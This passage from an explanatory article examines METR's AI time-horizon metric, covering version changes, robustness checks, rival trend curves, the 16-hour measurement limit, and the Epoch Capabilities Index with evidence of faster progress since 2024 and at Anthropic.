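| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
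| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the new tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria by more than chance would explain, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the setup. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The change of software cannot have caused the 35 per cent drop for the March 2023 GPT-4, for example, because METR measured that model with the new tasks on the old system before OpenAI withdrew it.

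The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. In version 1.0, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). In version 1.1, it ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, which is still a factor of about two in each direction. According to METR's list of limitations, the "true" horizon behind the earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. A difference of 10 or 20 per cent between two leading models therefore means very little.

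In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation, so the version 1.1 figures above are no longer current. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

### How far reasonable choices move the horizon

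METR's March 2026 analysis tried several other changes to the method. The next table adds ErnestScribbler's result for failed attempts.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28 to 47% higher |
| Correct for random error in human times | About 30% lower for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
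| Use other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only private tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

Some of the tasks rated longest are there because random error made their times too long, so random error does not cancel out. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for passing harder tasks than it did. Omitting failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes the same ratings too short. Nobody knows which error is larger for the longest tasks, and the effects in the table cannot simply be added together.

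A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon a lot. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15 per cent of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The public tasks include all five RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of these, while its predecessor had succeeded at most half the time on each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just especially good at tasks like those in RE-Bench, which ask for the best possible result on a measurable goal.

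Errors like these matter less for the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the slope on a logarithmic chart stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But the doubling time can change if the error differs between short and long tasks, as it did in the SWE-bench comparison. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and METR's list of limitations includes a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger contractors.

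### Objections and METR's answers

In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range and that their topics were public. It argued that an AI company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. One reader agreed that individual estimates were noisy and easy to game, but replied that the trend also rested on six years of earlier results and on other datasets. That answers the objection for the trend, but not for the latest estimates. Keeping the exact tasks private doesn't fully protect those estimates if a company can train on the same topics.

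METR's list of limitations raises a related problem. Companies train models on tasks that a program can check, and METR's tasks are of exactly this kind. Models may therefore do better on them than on equally long work that only a person can judge. (A later section compares these tidy tasks with work inside AI companies.)

METR also warns against applying a software horizon to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen or web pages was about 50 times shorter, possibly because the models had poor tools for clicking. On some sets of tasks, the time a task takes people may not predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance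 programming jobs, even though a job's price should be a rough guide to the hours it takes. METR doesn't explain this result in its list of limitations.

METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over jobs with an eight-hour day. The comparison is with a human newcomer, the tasks come mostly from software and security, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Even within software, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task under four hours. In the worked example, the model would fail about one in four one-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or more, particularly if mistakes are hard to notice.

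The chart omits some leading models because METR has limited staff and tends to prioritize models whose autonomy might pose a risk. In 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a published horizon.

Long time horizons are the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. None of METR's tasks took people more than 30 hours, so there are hardly any data on where the curve for such a model falls to zero. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. That November, it published results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving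 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

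## Whether the time-horizon trend is steady

METR's time horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, lie close to a straight line. Anyone who reads that line as steady progress assumes that the horizon will keep doubling in the same number of days and that every doubling of task length is an equally big step for an AI system. On the chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much height as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases.

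METR's formula builds in these equal steps. In the previous section's example, a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 whenever the human time doubles. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the log-odds by about 2 anywhere on the scale. A model with a 3-minute horizon should therefore complete about 12 per cent of 30-minute tasks, and one with a 30-minute horizon about 12 per cent of 5-hour tasks.

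### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

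One of the two methods replaces the straight line between human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend where the data bend. The only restriction is that difficulty can never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share one spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, but these predicted new results no better than simpler curves, probably because each system has too few results to determine a curve's shape.

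The other method adds item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together from a grid of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian treated tasks as the questions and AI systems as the students. In their method, human time helps to predict a task's difficulty, but two tasks that each take a person an hour can still differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had chosen a simpler approach for METR's original chart, in which human time alone sets the difficulty. That way, one model's horizon does not depend on how other models perform, and the result is directly in minutes.

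A flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods on results they had held back. They split the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both methods did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems the improvement could be due to chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the systems combined.

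Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions and learning how to submit an answer. METR found that this made up a large part of many 5-to-15-minute tasks. It increases a task's rated length without making the task harder for a machine.

The finding changes how to read rapid gains between 2 and 30 minutes. If all tasks in that range were equally hard, a system that solved just under half of the 2-minute tasks would also solve just under half of the 30-minute ones. A slight improvement would then move its horizon from under 2 minutes to over 30. That is almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace.

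Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend, and they point out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. They also plotted each system's ability score from the item-response method without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched them more closely than the revised horizons did. METR's line is therefore good evidence of steady gains in ability on this kind of task, although the labels in minutes are less reliable in the middle of the axis.

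### Rival curves through the same points

In its original paper, METR compared an exponential trend with two alternatives, using models released from 2019 to March 2025. The alternatives were a linear trend, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, in which it becomes infinite on a particular date. METR found that the exponential fitted much better than either.

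There is still an argument for expecting faster-than-exponential growth at some point. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. A straight line on METR's chart never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to bend upwards before anyone built such a system. METR calls this a good argument in its list of limitations, but warns that there is little data on how sharp the bend would be. In one forecasting model, changing only the assumption about the bend can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

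Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's version 1.1 data and found that they described the existing results equally well. Their forecasts are very different:

| Shape | Month-long horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
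| Power law (accelerating, as fitted) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | – | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The data barely changed his initial range of dates, so they contain almost no information about whether or when that would happen. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or a slightly faster power law. Moss then added the older models, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All four fitted poorly around a visible bend at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, after which the horizons rise more steeply.

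Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper.

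Ge and colleagues' S-curve typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But these errors are in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Five minutes is a small error for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, but a huge one for GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds. The S-curve's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers instead of two, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two error figures are not directly comparable.

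Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. They model capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training in step-by-step reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In their fit, the underlying models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of such staggered curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally flattens. On this account, the long exponential would be a series of separate breakthroughs and would end when they stopped. The researchers present this as a warning about existing forecasts and still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

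METR's answer to S-curves is that the early part looks like an exponential and cannot show where the top is. An invented example makes the difficulty clear. Three horizons start at 1 hour and at first double in every period, but two of them have a ceiling:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
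| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods the curves differ by at most 7 per cent. METR's confidence intervals often extend to a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to tell the three curves apart. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out a ceiling well above today's horizons.

### The rival curves and later measurements

The simple S-curve has already failed to fit new data. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. METR measured a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so a turning point in June would put the ceiling between three and four hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

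The two-component version is harder to test because it allows some growth after June 2026. Each component can at most double from its level on that date, so the horizon could grow by a little less than a factor of four. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass that limit early in 2027.

Some faster-than-exponential forecasts have also failed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included such a curve, in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. In August, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, and a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), an online discussion, called this strong evidence against the curve. The four-hour forecast did prove too early, since even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

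That same August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought very fast progress was possible, such as an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and described progress as somewhat faster but not much faster. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

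*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports an even faster trend using a different measure, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

Much of that speed comes from how the new horizon is defined. On a log-odds chart, the model's success rate and the contractors' are two sloping lines, and the new horizon is the task length at which they cross. If the contractors' line is three-quarters as steep as the model's, each doubling of the model's ordinary horizon lengthens the new one by four doublings. The result also depends on the contractors' failures, which METR considers a poor guide to human ability.

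A straight line that became steeper around 2024 describes the record better than the other shapes tried so far. If growth were still accelerating, doubling times should keep getting shorter. METR's version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and its latest figure, from November 2026, is about 110 days. The tasks changed in between, so this increase is only weak evidence against further acceleration.

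### How errors in the human times affect the trend

METR's calculation treats the time a human takes on each task as exact. In a robustness check dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, and the confidence intervals of the horizons became 14 per cent wider.

The horizons themselves proved much less certain. People differ greatly in how fast they work, and if METR's times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error would leave the trend's slope unchanged, but it would shift the date at which the trend reaches a given level by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months at the recent pace.

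If METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, the slope would be wrong too. The ratings of the hard tasks would be too short, and so would the newest models' horizons, so the true trend would be steeper than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned tasks this way.

Random errors probably have the opposite effect. To estimate its size, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it reduced Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With three other success curves, the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

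METR warns against relying on the exact numbers, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. But if the correction is roughly right, it lowers only the end of the trend line, so a trend drawn through the latest uncorrected points would look too steep. The drop for Opus 4.6 equals about 70 days of progress at the recent pace.

### Few tasks and training on similar ones

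METR has few tasks close in length to any one model's horizon. In 2025, for example, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, between one and four hours. If most of the tasks at a certain length are on one subject, a model that is good at that subject will appear to have jumped ahead. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any statistical choice.

*How to game the metr plot* suggests that the small number also makes the measure easier to influence, for example by training a model on cybersecurity contests. The post argues that a model's plain accuracy on HCAST is enough to predict the exponential trend. If so, any training that raises that accuracy would lengthen the horizon, even if the model got no better at other long tasks.

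It is difficult to keep METR's test from overestimating how well models do real work, because AI companies train models on similar automatically checked tasks. According to METR's list of limitations, avoiding this would require tasks more realistic than those used for training.

Training on automatically checked tasks has become much more important since o1-preview, so it has probably lengthened the newest models' horizons the most. The doubling time would be unaffected if this training had always lengthened horizons by the same factor, but a larger effect on newer models makes the trend steeper. Some of the steeper growth since 2024 may therefore be progress specific to automatically checked tasks. The existing data cannot show how much, because every task METR used for the trend has an automatic check.

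### Why measurements stopped at 16 hours

METR announced the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The limit comes from a shortage of longer tasks. To locate a 50% horizon well, a test needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

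Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, with the slope used in the earlier example. On 16-hour tasks, the first will succeed 50 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if those tasks were all unrelated to one another, chance could easily move the share a model solves by nine points in either direction, so it is very hard to distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 32-hour one with this test.

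Running each task more often would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of the time, a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. Under METR's formula, the figure would be about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent. Better measurements therefore required new and longer tasks. METR's progress report for February 2026 had already noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

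### Longer tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new set includes tasks with much longer estimated human times than the old one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. (METR's separate tests of work that calls for judgement come up in a later section.)

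A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year, so small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in yearly growth. The last column of the next table applies each pace to the ten months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 (late November 2025, with a horizon of about five hours) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon in September 2026 |
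|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, version 1.0 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| Models since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times | 24 hours |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 10 times | 33 hours |
| Models since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 52 hours |

If the working week means 40 hours and is GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, the result falls between the two fastest trends and is nearly three times what the long-run trend implies. It is also at the upper end of Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours and gave about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Two models measured on different sets of tasks can't establish a trend, but they make it unlikely that growth has returned to the pace of 2019 to 2023.

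The higher starting point also brings forward the dates that forecasters read off the chart. In its list of limitations, METR was still citing the original extrapolation in January 2026, which had models reaching a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. From 40 hours in September 2026, reaching 167 hours takes about two more doublings. Those would be complete in spring 2027 at 110 days each, and by the end of that year even at the long-run pace of 196 days.

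These dates depend on how long people take to do very long tasks, and those times are often estimates. In version 1.1, METR had no reliable timing for 29 per cent of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults. If an estimate is off by a factor of four, a task rated at a 40-hour week could take 10 hours or 160.

An error shared by all the long tasks would also change the doubling time. If the time horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 in ten months, it doubles three times, or about once every 100 days. But if the tasks rated at 40 hours really take people only 20, it doubles only twice, or about once every 150 days, and the estimated growth rate falls from about 12-fold a year to about 5-fold.

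Even if every task were timed perfectly, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI could change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should rise as evenly with human time beyond 30 hours as it did over most of the shorter range. If difficulty hardly rises between a day and a week, as it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, time horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, the chart could show a plateau while models were still improving at the same rate.

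## The Epoch Capabilities Index and claims of acceleration

METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours until it had longer tasks. A capability index covers a wide range of ability by combining many benchmarks, so it can use old ones to distinguish between weak models and new ones to distinguish between strong models. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of this index to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

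### Joining tests through the models that took both

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of human time. A model whose capability C equals the difficulty D should score 50 per cent. The log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so each extra point of capability raises them by the slope α. A program fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once, without using release dates or computing budgets.

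Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, both of difficulty 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes only about 13 points. This makes ARC-AGI good at separating models near 145 but poor at separating models that are all far above that level or all far below it.

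An invented example shows how the method compares two models with no test in common. Model A has taken only an easy test, and model B only a hard one. Two linking models have taken both, and their capabilities are set at 135 and 145 to fix the scale. The table gives scores, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linking model | 62% (0.5) | 5% (−3.0) | 135 (fixed) |
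| Second linking model | 82% (1.5) | 27% (−1.0) | 145 (fixed) |
| A | 73% (1.0) | Not taken | 140 |
| B | Not taken | 31% (−0.8) | 146 |

The two linking models are ten points of capability apart. Their log-odds differ by 1 on the easy test and by 2 on the hard test, so the slopes are 0.1 and 0.2. A test's difficulty is the capability at which the log-odds would reach zero, which is 130 for the easy test and 150 for the hard one. A's log-odds of 1.0 on the easy test give it a capability of 130 + 1.0/0.1, or 140. B's log-odds of −0.8 on the hard test give it a capability of 150 − 0.8/0.2, or 146. B is the stronger model even though its score is less than half of A's. The formula also predicts that A would get about 12 per cent on the hard test and B about 83 per cent on the easy one.

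### Few shared tests and a single ability

Without the linking models, this comparison would be impossible, because adding 20 points to both the hard test's difficulty and B's capability would leave every predicted score the same. With only a few linking models, the result depends heavily on them. If a better prompt had raised the second linking model's score on the hard test from 27 to 35 per cent, the estimate of B's capability would drop from 146 to about 144, although nobody had tested B again.

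Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores, and found more outliers when they relaxed this rule. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near either end give little information about how strong a model is. Similarly, if nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, it's impossible to tell from the data exactly how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

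The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves recognising places from pictures, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern behind the scores, strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

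A single number still predicts most scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The yearly rise of the best models also changed little when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. But the mix of benchmarks affects how high a company's models score if they are unusually good at one kind of work. If the index included more programming tests, Claude models would rise relative to Gemini models even if neither changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

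The researchers also checked whether companies' attention to particular benchmarks inflated the index. Models did slightly better on benchmarks that leading companies had reported than on others. The difference equaled about two and a half months of progress, which was small enough to be due to chance.

### What one point on the index means

Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's current scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-4 at about 126, with an interval from 121 to 130 for GPT-4. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19 per cent higher on the second. Neither percentage measures a difference in ability, because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, and no index of this kind can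 show that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

Gaps between models are more meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 20 per cent of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the first scale and 16 per cent on the second, a difference that comes from new data and a revised method. Changing the units also leaves ratios of slopes the same. If the index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the second slope is twice the first, and it still would be if every score were multiplied by ten.

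That ratio shows a doubling of the pace only if each point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that, on any given benchmark, ten points always add the same amount to the log-odds. Other measures can grow exponentially while the index rises steadily. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady 15 points a year would have meant horizons growing eightfold every year.

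The shape of the formula is also a choice. Ho and colleagues tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line between 0 and 100 per cent, and it predicted held-back scores about as well as the S-curve. The straight line treats a rise from 50 to 60 per cent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 85 to 95, while the S-curve treats the second rise as three times as large. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces the effect of this choice, because a model near the top of one test will be in the middle of another. Some effect remains for the strongest models, which have few harder tests to take.

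### The Y-axis problem

Critics of benchmark charts call this difficulty with units the Y-axis problem. The choice of tasks can distort the shape of an index's curve, as it can for a single benchmark, even if the index ranks models correctly. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year up to 130 and by 20 points a year after that. If a point above 130 represents half as much progress as a point below it, the rate of progress hasn't changed.

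Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily cancel their distortions. Benchmark makers tend to test similar subjects and design their tests to separate the models available at the time. Twenty benchmarks that show the same bend may therefore provide only two or three independent pieces of evidence. On this view, researchers should use benchmarks to rank models or record milestones, but not draw conclusions from slopes.

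The best reply is to check the index against a measure with different units. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the single benchmarks they could test. The time horizon is in minutes of human work, which people can interpret without knowing how the index was built. If both measures bend at about the same time, an odd choice of benchmarks in one of them is less likely to be the cause.

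This reply is stronger evidence for a large bend than for any exact ratio. The same question about equal steps applies to METR's logarithmic scale. Both measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so unusually fast improvement in those two fields could bend both lines while other abilities kept improving at their old pace.

### Human groups on the index

Putting people on the same scale is one way to give the numbers meaning. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this by treating groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. It kept the original scale, on which WinoGrande is zero.

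| Group | Capability | A model near that level |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus (slightly higher) |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | – |
| Top performer | 4.53 | – |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, was at 2.81. The lab concluded that the best models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. Extending the trend, it predicted the best models would reach the level of top performers in October 2027.

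Most of the groups have only two to four scores each. The "top performer" line is based on two scores of 90 per cent, one from a GeoBench player and one from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a mathematics test. The domain experts' position comes from two groups' scores on GPQA Diamond and an estimate for MMLU by the benchmark's creators. One of the four scores for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science student. The forecast's interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, looks far too narrow for a target based on two people.

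The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the lab included. It removed 8 of the 38, mainly common-sense tests and visual puzzles that people find easy. With all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Studies had mostly given average people tests that are hard for AI and easy for humans, while experts had taken difficult science tests. The scale rates a test's difficulty by how hard it is for AI, so the average people's high scores were counted as great ability.

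A later version with four abilities instead of one avoids part of this problem. By summer 2026 it placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge, but below most of the groups on abstract puzzles. It had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations, and the positions of the human groups changed noticeably in four of its ten runs. Separate scales are a sound idea, but there are too few human results to say when models passed a given group on any of them. A reader of the lab's first post pointed out that the people whom models had supposedly passed are still employable. The lab replied that its labels describe accuracy on closed test questions and do not show that a model can do an expert's job.

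### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also used the index to look for changes of pace. They used a program to fit two straight lines to the best models' capabilities and to find the date where the lines met, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports almost the same result, a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, and adds that METR's horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October.

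A method that chooses where to place a break in a trend will sometimes find one where there is none. To measure this risk, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the pace of progress never changed. Their program reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent when the data were noisier or the period was less favourable. It detected real changes quickly, usually finding a doubling of the pace within two or three months. They recommend using the method as a warning to be followed by further checks.

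Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. For each measure, it fitted eight possible curves to the earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. The ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described these three measures best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

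WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. Its results also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked tasks. The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is good in those fields and much weaker elsewhere.

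### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The claim about Anthropic concerns a second, later acceleration. Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

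METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's calculation | Growth compared with the earlier period |
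|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row accounts for chance but not for the choice of method, which the second row shows matters just as much. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

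The break date can greatly change such a ratio. Suppose an index normally rises by 1 point a month, one model adds an extra 6 points, and the old pace then resumes. Over the 12 months around that model's release, the index rises by 18 points instead of 12, which is 1.5 times the usual pace. Over the three months around it, the index rises by 9 points instead of 3, which is three times the usual pace.

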